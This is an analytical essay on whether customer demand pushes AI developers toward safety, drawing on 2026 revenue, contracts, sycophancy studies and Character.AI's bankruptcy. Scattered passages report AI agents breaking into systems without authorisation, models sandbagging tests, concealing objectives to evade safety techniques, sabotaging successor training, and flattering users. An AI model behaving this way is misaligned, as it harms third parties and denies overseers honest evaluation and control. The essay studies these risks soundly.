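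Observers have offered several other explanations. Mowshowitz blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus but were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Mowshowitz also mentions the rule that Anthropic must store Fable customers' data, and claims that customers use less AI in the summer. An article on Huxiu adds that OpenAI released a stronger model in July, that Meta and Microsoft were using more of their own AI tools, and that Chinese open-weight models were competing on price.

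Anthropic may also have been unable to serve everyone who wanted to buy. It spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on short-term computing capacity, which cost much more than the capacity it had reserved years ahead. It probably wouldn't have done this if it had computers sitting idle. If a shortage of capacity limited sales, slower growth is weak evidence of what customers wanted.

It is also unclear how much of the lost growth went to OpenAI. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, well below the nearly $70 billion investors had expected, according to *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售，市场重新审视增长与资本开支* (吕, 2026). But Huxiu attributes most of that gap to accounting.

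Accounting also makes the two companies' totals hard to compare. Suppose a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company, which keeps $20. Anthropic would count $100 as revenue and $20 as a cost. In *Anthropic, First Read*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found this practice in Anthropic's prospectus. OpenAI would count only $80 as revenue, if 赵's account of its method is right. Anthropic can report higher revenue than OpenAI even when customers spend the same amount on each.

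### Why nobody can isolate the effect of the retention rule

The rule requiring 30 days of data storage is the most interesting of these explanations, because Anthropic introduced it as a safeguard against misuse. If it drove customers away, Anthropic lost business because of a safety measure.

At least one very large customer reacted to concerns about data retention. Two days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Hale (2026) reported in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* that Microsoft had restricted its staff's use of the model. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would change its position on data retention because "they'll see it in the revenue", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Anthropic did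 change it. But even the Microsoft example is ambiguous, because Microsoft was also moving work to its own tools.

Total revenue can't settle the question. The rule took effect three weeks before the quarter began, and OpenAI's new model, the price cuts and the capacity shortage all affected that quarter. Fable 5 had other problems. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) describes a turbulent launch, and CX Today's coverage that month also refers to a shutdown of the model. Customers who rejected Fable could stay on older Claude models, so Anthropic may have lost only part of their spending.

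Anthropic could make a much better estimate from its own records. It knows which customers had zero-retention agreements before June, so it could compare their spending with that of similar customers who had never asked for one. A new rival model or a price cut should affect both groups, while the retention rule should mainly affect the customers who had agreements.

Suppose customers with zero-retention agreements had supplied a fifth of revenue in the second quarter, and their spending then grew by 20% while everyone else's grew by 50%. At these invented growth rates, the rule might have cost Anthropic about $700 million, slightly more than it lost to lower prices. Comparing the two groups would still be imperfect, because the customers with agreements probably include more banks and hospitals, which may adopt new models more slowly for other reasons.

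The autumn recovery in usage is also weak evidence, because Anthropic began letting eligible customers use Fable without storage in September, the same month it cut prices and released better models. Customer-held storage became available on November 23, as Bonifacic reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026). Usage had already been rising for weeks by then.

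### Customers' reactions to the July incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered real systems without authorisation. Incidents like these could be good tests of customers' demand for safety, because customers suddenly learn something about how safe a developer is. A worried customer could leave, postpone a purchase, ask for new contract terms or give its agents less freedom.

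The spending data show no sign that customers left OpenAI in large numbers. It had the most popular agent platform in VentureBeat's August survey, and in early September its sales on OpenRouter passed Anthropic's. OpenAI had released a strong new model in the meantime, so it may have lost some cautious customers but gained more who wanted the model. These figures also only compare the two companies, so they would not show whether customers were equally alarmed by both.

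Postponed purchases are harder to detect. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending by the heaviest AI spenders among more than 85,000 US businesses on Ramp peaked in July, the month of the incidents. 赵 cites Ramp data in which businesses kept using more AI while their spending was flat at best, because cheaper open-weight models had lowered the average price. If the break-in had frightened customers, they would probably have used less AI.

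There is a little more evidence that customers gave agents less freedom. In VentureBeat's survey, the share of companies that let agents change live systems without review, or planned to, fell sharply between July and August. That is consistent with a reaction to the break-in, but it may only reflect a change in who answered the survey.

Spending data would not show new contract terms, but a company such as TermScout could check whether agreements signed after July more often require a developer to report incidents or accept a higher liability cap. Developers could publish the same information about their own contracts without naming customers.

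Businesses may also have had good reasons not to react. The break-in was at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing. A bank whose refund agent could reach only card transactions might reasonably have decided that the news had little to do with its own agent. A bank that wanted to leave OpenAI had no obviously safer alternative, since Anthropic had just disclosed a similar problem.

### The Pentagon dispute

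Customers can also punish a developer for refusing to relax its limits. The clearest case began when the US Department of Defense tried to renegotiate its terms for using Claude. Anthropic's terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which act without human involvement. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It argued that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, so a supplier did not need to ban it.

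The department regarded Claude as the best model available, and replacing it would have been expensive and disruptive. "The problem for these guys is they are that good," a defence official told Axios. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until the end of the week to loosen the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. Nolan recounts in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that President Trump announced that he had told every federal agency to give up Anthropic's technology, and that the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Axios had reported beforehand that the designation would require everyone who did business with the Pentagon to certify that they didn't use Claude. Eight of the ten largest US companies were using Claude at the time.

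That requirement would give other customers a reason to leave, whatever they thought of the dispute. For example, a manufacturer that earns $200 million a year from the Pentagon and saves $5 million a year by using Claude would drop Claude.

Anthropic sued. On March 26, a federal judge restricted the government's actions while the case continued, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The judge called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Dubach, and found that the government had not followed fair procedures. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, but in September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that request was still pending when the company published its prospectus in late October.

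Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. It says customers might delay purchases, not buy at all, or demand extra protection in their contracts. A prospectus has to disclose risks, so this warning is not evidence that many customers have done so.

Any other businesses that pulled back were too few to stop Anthropic's growth. It passed OpenAI in business customers on Ramp in April, and its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter. This growth doesn't show that customers rewarded the refusal, though some may have been impressed that Anthropic stood by its terms. The court order in March probably reassured contractors, and demand for Claude's coding tools was rising quickly at the same time.

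The Pentagon is an unusual customer because it belongs to a government that can make other companies stop buying from a developer. A bank that disliked Anthropic's rules could only take its own money elsewhere. But the conflict had a more ordinary cause, which is that the Pentagon wanted a more useful product and most of the people whom surveillance or autonomous weapons might harm were not part of the sale. A drug company that wants looser limits on biology questions is in a similar position, although its purposes are usually harmless.

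Other customers evade a developer's limits without asking. According to Fried, Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms. Some outside experts believe that much of this was distillation, which means sending a model enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Huxiu reports that Anthropic deliberately limited its revenue from distillation in the third quarter. Enforcing its rules may therefore have contributed to the slowdown, whereas a developer that did not enforce its rules would have kept the revenue.

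Revenue from many businesses can nevertheless make it easier for a developer to refuse a powerful customer. In 2025, losing either of its two largest customers would have cost Anthropic 12% of its revenue. By 2026 it depended less on any single buyer, so it could better afford to lose one over a principle. Business demand can support safety in this way even if no customer asks for safety, but only when the developer's leaders already want to refuse.

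### Why developers' safety frameworks look alike

Supporters of the "race to the top" can point to developers' policies as well as their sales. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks with a similar structure. If they copied Anthropic to avoid losing customers, competition would be spreading safety practices even though the effect wouldn't appear in revenue figures.

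Dubach points out that regulation could also explain the similarity, since all three developers faced similar pressure from regulators and may have arrived at similar documents independently. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If competition is responsible, developers should also copy practices that regulators have shown no interest in, and developers with many business customers should copy them sooner. If regulation is responsible, the frameworks should be most alike on the subjects that regulators care about, and developers should be quicker to weaken the parts that no law requires.

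One event in February 2026 fits the second prediction better. On the same day that the Pentagon threatened to stop using Claude, Anthropic said it would soften the central commitment of its framework. Axios reported that Anthropic argued one company cannot keep a safety pledge when its rivals are under no such constraint. According to Dubach, the new version was not binding.

If business customers had been paying for the original commitment, Anthropic would have had a commercial reason to keep it and might have expected to lose sales when it didn't. Instead, its revenue grew by 144% in the following quarter. Growth from better products could have hidden some customers' disappointment. But Anthropic knows more than anyone about why businesses buy Claude, and it evidently did not expect these customers to make up for the cost of keeping a promise that its competitors had not made.

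## Why the pressure does not reach consumer products

Suppose an employee of the bank uses ChatGPT at work to summarise disputed charges and at home to talk about a failing marriage. The same model may answer both times, but the bank's lawyers read the contract that covers the work conversation, while the employee accepted OpenAI's standard terms for the one at home. The conversation about the marriage is probably more sensitive, but it gets less protection.

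### One developer, two sets of terms

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, covers individuals in most of Europe but excludes data the company processes for business customers. The table compares what OpenAI and Anthropic offer each group.

| | Business customer | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| Training on conversations | OpenAI: only if the customer opts in | OpenAI: allowed unless the user opts out |
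| Storage | OpenAI: up to 30 days by default, or zero retention with approval. Anthropic: zero retention for eligible organisations | OpenAI: until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 more days. Anthropic: stores chats on every consumer plan |
| Notice of changes | OpenAI: written notice before it withdraws zero retention from a customer | OpenAI: a published policy for the whole region |
| Controls | OpenAI: retention settings for each project. Anthropic: customer-held keys and a log of staff access, if eligible | OpenAI: deleting chats, temporary chats, refusing personalised advertisements |
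| Remedies | Claims under the contract, usually up to 12 months' fees, and a defence against copyright suits | Rights under European law to see, correct and delete data, and to complain to a regulator |

OpenAI can train on an individual's data unless they opt out, but it can train on a business's data only if the business opts in. This difference matters because many people never change a default setting.

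Consumers who pay for a subscription are still in a different position from business customers. Anthropic already stored conversations on its free and paid consumer plans, so its June 2026 rule about storing Fable prompts changed nothing for individuals. Businesses with zero data retention stood to lose that protection, and within three months they had persuaded Anthropic to change the rule.

Employees don't control the stronger protection they get at work either. According to OpenAI, administrators of a company's ChatGPT account can read what staff type. For an employee who discusses their marriage with ChatGPT, that could be worse than OpenAI storing the conversation.

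Most of the remedies the table lists for individuals come from legislation. European users did not have to negotiate for the right to delete a chat, and OpenAI would gain little by granting it to some users and not others.

### Why an individual has so little influence

A bank might sensibly spend $50,000 checking a supplier before signing a $2 million contract. Nobody would do that for a $20 subscription, and a developer wouldn't answer a 200-question form from one subscriber. Individuals can try a chatbot before paying, but a trial reveals even less about rare or gradual harms than a bank's pilot does.

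Parents have a particularly hard time checking, because they don't see most of the conversations. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother said her son stopped eating, withdrew from his family and cut himself after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters. The family had set screen time limits and parental controls and kept him off social media. She learned what the chatbots had been telling him only when she searched his phone.

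Individuals also usually lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. If bad advice from a chatbot cost a million people $40 each, the total would be $40 million, as much as the bank's worst accident in the earlier example. The bank would call its lawyers over a loss that size, but no user would pay a lawyer to recover $40, and many would never connect the loss with the chatbot. The users could sue as a group, but only if someone noticed that they had all been harmed in the same way.

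When the product is free, even an informed user can't reward the developer for safety by paying a higher fee, as the businesses in Tsoy's model do. The developer has to recover the cost of safety in some other way, such as through people using the product more or recommending it to their friends.

### Money from time and advertising

A developer that sells advertisements earns more when people spend more time using its product. If it earns two cents for each hour of conversation, and giving its chatbot a warmer personality raises average use from five hours a month to six, revenue rises by 20% whether the extra hour helped the user or replaced time with friends. Businesses that pay by the token also pay more when they use more, but they see the waste on their bills and employ staff to reduce it.

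Advertising also gives a developer a reason to analyse private conversations. In Europe, OpenAI uses past chats to choose advertisements for people on its free and cheapest paid plans if they consent. Those who refuse can either accept advertisements based on the current chat or choose a free version with no advertisements but tighter usage limits.

Companion apps have an especially direct reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) points out that their income from subscriptions, purchases and advertising depends on engagement, which gives them a motive to answer a goodbye with something that makes the user stay. The researchers expected one app in their study, Flourish, to behave differently because it focuses on mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a social purpose as well as profit.

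The incentive to maximise the time users spend chatting is weaker when conversations are expensive to run. A developer that charges a flat $20 a month would make the most money from subscribers who rarely chat. But it also needs them to renew, and people who have become attached to a chatbot are more likely to renew.

### Whether users prefer flattery

Developers would have little reason to make chatbots flatter people if people disliked flattery. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which includes taking the user's side when the user is wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

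The same researchers ran two experiments with 1,604 people. Half read a reply to an imaginary dispute, and the other half discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers rated them 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the AI again. They also became more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

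These results may exaggerate the appeal of flattery. In the experiment with real conflicts, the researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have disliked being condemned more than they enjoyed being flattered.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots in random order: a sycophantic one, a neutral one that offered several perspectives, and one that challenged them. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with about a third expected by chance. These people were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, while those who chose the challenging chatbot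 were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Nearly half preferred one of the two less flattering chatbots, so a developer could still find customers for one.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that markets reward flattery. In the study, 1,500 people made a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Before deciding, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to a more sycophantic version, and some to neither. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They also seemed less willing to use it again, in a test where their answer could affect which chatbot they got, though this result was statistically weaker.

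Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. They conclude that market forces are not pushing AI toward greater sycophancy. Even the ordinary chatbot's advice did some good by bringing people with opposite first inclinations closer together. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had predicted that it would push them apart.

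These findings conflict less than they seem. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was already sycophantic, making 63% more arguments for a user's first inclination than against it. Their results suggest that people don't want more flattery than they now get, but a developer that offered much less might still lose users. People may also want different things from different conversations. Someone choosing investments can lose money on bad advice, whereas someone describing a quarrel with a sister may mostly want sympathy.

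Users who like a product may not notice that it is harming them. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom talked to a chatbot about personal matters every other day. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations than those with the neutral one, but became less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 instead of 5.70. They spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and nobody knows whether it would grow or fade over a year. But people whose friendships gradually become a little less satisfying are unlikely to blame a chatbot that makes them feel better.

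The feature that may be causing the harm also makes people rate the product highly and come back. This is a serious problem for Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation, which relies on buyers discovering poor quality.

A vigilant minority can sometimes protect other customers, as large banks might do for small firms. Some consumers try to do the same. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found that about 9.5% expressed serious concern, for instance that it could validate harmful thoughts. But other users welcomed the constant support, and some compared it to therapy. Vigilant banks face no such opposition from other customers, because no bank wants its supplier to leak more data.

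### The Character.AI case

Character.AI is the clearest example of a consumer AI company that faced heavy pressure over safety. Former Google researchers founded it in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion two years later. In 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user in Florida, died by suicide after a breakdown closely connected to a romantic and sexual relationship with one of its characters (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Other families also sued, claiming their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using the app (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The company settled several of these cases early in 2026.

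In 2025 the company stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its competitors' policies, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The Kentucky Attorney General still filed a complaint in January 2026, alleging that the product encouraged suicide, self-injury and isolation.

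Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account, its business was unsustainable even without the legal costs. The bankruptcy is therefore not clear evidence that the market punished an unsafe product.

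Character.AI spent an average of $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing Koebler's outlet, 404 Media. The company added advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, but in August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. A profitable company might have paid the same settlements and carried on.

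The bankruptcy then put users' conversations up for sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some of the chats were about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money, but under the proposed terms the buyer would not have had to follow that policy or delete data when users asked.

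Two days after Character.AI's bankruptcy filing, a coalition of states warned the court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The coalition later set nine conditions. In early November, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company's draft sale contract included none of them. On November 23, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the terms.

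On December 2 the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million for the app, its brand, its AI models and some other assets. Disney will pay a further $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) promises that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Adults' accounts and chat histories will move with the app so that they can keep using it. The court still has to approve the sale, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8.

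Even if the brand and the models were worth nothing, the winning bid comes to only about $1.50 per US account. At that price, no single user's objection could have mattered to the company or the buyer. A business with zero data retention wouldn't have needed to object, because there would have been little of its data to sell. The danger extends beyond Character.AI, since OpenAI's policy also allows it to transfer individuals' data to a successor if it goes bankrupt.

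### Customers, courts and regulators

Very little of the pressure for safety seems to have come from customers. More than a year after Setzer's death, Kentucky's complaint put the number of monthly users at over 20 million. When the company introduced filters and age checks, users complained, and 404 Media quoted one who thought the new model felt "lobotomized". Some of the complaints were about advertisements and cheaper models, so they don't prove that users opposed safety. But if the company had listened only to these users, it would probably have removed the filters.

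Parents wanted Character.AI to be safer, but they didn't use it themselves and often didn't know that their children did. They had to work through courts and politicians. The families' lawsuits added to the company's costs and drew attention to the deaths, while regulators pressed for age checks. The company presented its restrictions on minors as its own decision. That may have been partly true, but the restrictions came after the first deaths had become public and the pressure had begun.

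The states probably also deserve much of the credit for keeping children's accounts out of the sale. They had asked for this, and the company announced it nine days after they went to court. However, a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 may still have an account that counts as an adult's. The states also wanted other sensitive data left out, but the announcement excludes only minors' accounts.

Lawsuits worked here partly because a child's death is an obvious and terrible loss. A family will spend years in court over it, and a jury will understand it. People are unlikely to sue because three weeks with a chatbot made their friendships slightly less satisfying, even if this happens to 50 million of them. The suits also came only after the harm had been done.

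### What consumers get from business demand

Consumers do gain something from what businesses pay for, because the two groups often use the same models. If Anthropic trains Claude to admit uncertainty because banks want that, Claude should also admit it to someone asking about a lump. Consumers should also benefit from training that makes a model follow rules, invent fewer facts or resist hidden instructions in a web page. Because these improvements are part of the model, removing them from the consumer version would usually cost a developer more than leaving them in.

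Filters and classifiers around the model reach consumers only if the developer also installs them in the consumer product. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic also applies Fable's classifiers in its consumer apps, so individuals use the safer version whether or not they want it.

Protections that depend on a business customer's contract or staff don't extend to consumers. An individual doesn't get zero data retention, an encryption key, a fixed model version or a team that reads activity logs. A bank's $50 limit on its refund agent doesn't protect someone whose personal agent has access to a savings account.

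The training that business customers pay for also leaves some consumer problems unsolved. The bank will test whether its refund agent pays the right person. It has no reason to test whether lonely customers become attached to the agent, because few people have long personal conversations with a refund agent. Training against emotional dependence therefore needs other funding.

Some business customers may even want the opposite. A company that builds a companion app on another developer's model, for example, may want a model that keeps people talking. Such a company can also change the model. According to Bot Mutiny, Character.AI eventually saved money by adapting open-weight models instead of building its own. Adapting a model can strengthen or weaken the restraint its original developer trained into it. Selling to businesses therefore aligns a developer's incentives with safety only if those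 businesses' own customers want safety.

Consumer brands also have reasons to be careful. In 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o drew a public backlash for being too sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days, although no contract required it to. A company with hundreds of millions of users may care more about avoiding a scandal than about gaining a few more minutes of their time, which could help explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found no rise in sycophancy. Advertisers may add to this caution, since few companies want their ads to appear beside a conversation about suicide.

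But companies face scandals only over behavior that people notice. The GPT-4o update was so flattering that users mocked it. A slightly more flattering model that made people a little more dependent each month would probably attract no headlines, and might get better reviews.

### Consumer protection law

Under consumer protection law, a regulator can do things that individuals can't. It can demand internal documents, which is the closest an individual gets to the bank's questionnaire and audit. It can combine millions of losses that are each too small for anyone to sue over. It can also require the same protection for every user, including those who pay nothing or never read the terms.

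The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has begun to investigate the leading AI developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. *FTC Demands Answers From OpenAI and Anthropic About AI Safety* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that the agency wants information about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy practices. The subpoenas don't mean that either company broke the law, and the investigation could end without any changes to their products.

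The law is strongest when a company has made a clear promise. Character.AI told users that it did not sell personal information, so the states could cite that statement when it tried to sell the data. Even without such a promise, federal law forbids companies to share the personal information of children under 13 unless a parent has given verified permission.

Emotional dependence will be harder to regulate. A company that never promised to make its users less lonely hasn't deceived them, and a regulator that calls the product unfair will hear from many adults who say it is the best part of their day. The regulator would need evidence from trials longer than three weeks, probably using developers' records of how people's behaviour changes over months. The FTC could demand such records, but a user would have no way to get them.

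Businesses could also benefit from these inquiries. The FTC is asking about safety incidents, which developers may prefer not to describe in detail to customers. If the FTC publishes its findings, the bank's security team could use them to check the answers its suppliers gave before the bank signed the contract.

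## Why the pressure is weak against catastrophic risks

A chatbot that makes people lonelier harms its own users, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have dealt with the developer. Some of the worst dangers also arise before the developer has anything to sell. Tsoy's model leaves out such risks, so a different example is needed to show how far a developer's own interests would go toward preventing them.

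### How much a developer would spend

Suppose a developer is about to build a new model. If it spends x billion dollars on making the model safe, the chance that the model causes a disaster is

0.01 · e^(−x)

where e is about 2.72. The chance is 1% if the developer spends nothing, and each extra billion removes about 63% of whatever risk remains. A disaster would ruin the developer, but the company is worth $500 billion and cannot lose more than that. (These figures are invented.)

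The developer wants to keep the sum of its safety spending and its expected loss as low as possible. In billions of dollars, that sum is

x + 500 × 0.01 · e^(−x) = x + 5e^(−x)

The company should keep spending until one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar. That happens when 5e^(−x) = 1, so x = ln 5, or about 1.6. If the full harm is $10 trillion, the same calculation for the whole world uses 100 instead of 5, and the right amount is ln 100, or about 4.6.

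| | Developer's own choice | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $1.6 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Chance of disaster | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Developer's expected loss | $1 billion | $50 million |
| The world's expected loss | $20 billion | $1 billion |

The last $3 billion of spending would save the world $19 billion, but it would save the developer only $950 million, so the developer stops spending at $1.6 billion. A developer worth $100 billion or less would spend nothing, although its model could do just as much damage.

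Customers could narrow the gap if they were willing to pay for safety. Suppose business customers would together suffer another $500 billion of the harm. If they bargained as a single buyer, the developer would act as though it had $1 trillion at stake, and the chance of disaster would fall to 0.1%, still ten times the right level. In practice, customers buy separately, and each has almost no reason to pay for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. Insurance may not close the gap either. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

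The example probably understates what some developers would spend, because it counts only money. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and anyone who believes that has good reason to spend more than the company's accounts would justify. But the example may also overstate what spending can do. If researchers don't yet know how to keep a very capable model under control, an extra $3 billion might achieve little, and the developer would need more time instead.

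### Rare failures and misleading tests

Even a customer who wanted to pay for the safer model would have trouble identifying it. Suppose one developer spends $1.6 billion on the safety of each model and a rival spends $4.6 billion. After each had released 100 models, the chance of having caused no disaster would be 82% for the first developer and 99% for the rival, so their records would most likely look identical.

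Customers therefore have to rely on tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It concludes that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, and in experiments some have performed worse in tests than in other settings, which could hide a dangerous ability.

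In one study, researchers trained models to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Tests that miss such a common problem are unlikely to catch one that appears only in rare conditions.

Evidence that AI systems are safe could get weaker as AI advances. According to Nolan, Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Even an honest developer could therefore have weaker evidence to offer a bank in two years than it has today.

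### Danger before any sale

A customer can refuse to buy a finished model, but by then the developer may have been using it for months. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan quotes the prospectus's warning that a misaligned model in internal use could undermine that work, introduce weaknesses into the training of future models, or operate outside the company's controls.

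OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test, not while serving a customer. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's guess, but the harm he describes could happen even if nobody bought the model.

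Outsiders can also gain access to a model that isn't on general sale. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes how an unauthorised group got into a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for the public. The group did this on the day Anthropic announced the model, through a contractor's access to another company's systems.

The bank has some interest in what happens inside its supplier, because a misaligned model could plant a flaw in its successor, and the bank might later buy that successor and be harmed by the flaw. But the bank can do little about this except ask questions or turn down the new model once it exists.

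Governments can also act too late. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's two most powerful models, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article. The article distinguishes this suspension from a pause in building the next model, which would have to begin before that model's release. A customer boycott could also come too late, because it could take money away from a finished model but could not undo anything the model had done during development.

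### The reward for moving fast

Customers also want the strongest model as soon as they can get it. They asked for the hacking model that Anthropic was withholding, and Anthropic's growth slowed in a quarter when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes using AI to build better AI its core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. This process has sped up since the summer of 2026, and Amodei gives it as the first of two reasons for slowing down. Customers who always pay for the best model therefore reward developers for going further with work that Amodei considers dangerous.

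Suppose six more weeks of safety work would cut the chance of disaster in the earlier example from 0.2% to 0.1%. The delay is worth $10 billion to the world but only $500 million to the developer. If impatient customers would take $2 billion of business to a rival, the developer won't wait. If the rival also had to wait six weeks, customers would have no better alternative. The delay might then cost each developer only $300 million, so both would gain from waiting, though neither would wait alone.

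Bengio and colleagues write that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are widely spread, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties. For example, when people use AI to create sexual images of others without their consent, the victims bear the harm rather than the developer. They also write that a company that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Countries face a similar choice if they believe that other countries are not adopting safety measures.

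These are mostly claims about what incentives "may" do, and some of the behaviour that Bengio and colleagues report is evidence against them. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models might help novices make biological weapons. Few customers gained anything from those safeguards, so customer demand probably wasn't the main reason for them. Twelve companies also published or updated safety frameworks that year. But there is little evidence so far of how well such frameworks work, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

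The review covers evidence published before December 2025. Competition became much fiercer after that, and Anthropic's decisions in 2026 show how this affected a developer that had made unusually strong promises.

### Anthropic's change of pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop if its safeguards fell short. The newsletter Memorandum reports that the revised policy triggers a pause only when Anthropic leads the field and there is also a material risk of catastrophe. Independent evaluators noted that this was substantially harder to trigger than the old commitment. If every developer adopted the same rule, one in second place could continue however dangerous its model was, and two developers that each believed the other was slightly ahead would both continue.

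Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that if Anthropic paused while less careful developers continued, the world would be no safer and only the leader of the race would change. Memorandum calls this argument coherent but notes that participants in every arms race have reasoned the same way.

RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on a similar argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when your company goes fast, but only a 60% chance when anyone else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. That follows if the numbers are accurate, but any developer that considers itself the most careful will reach the same conclusion, and at most one of them can be right about being the most careful.

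According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic said in a June report that it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. The reasoning, as a Fudan University summary gives it, is that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. The commercial part of this argument depends on the assumption that customers would not wait for the more careful developer.

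Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company would let in outside evaluators regardless of what other developers did, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

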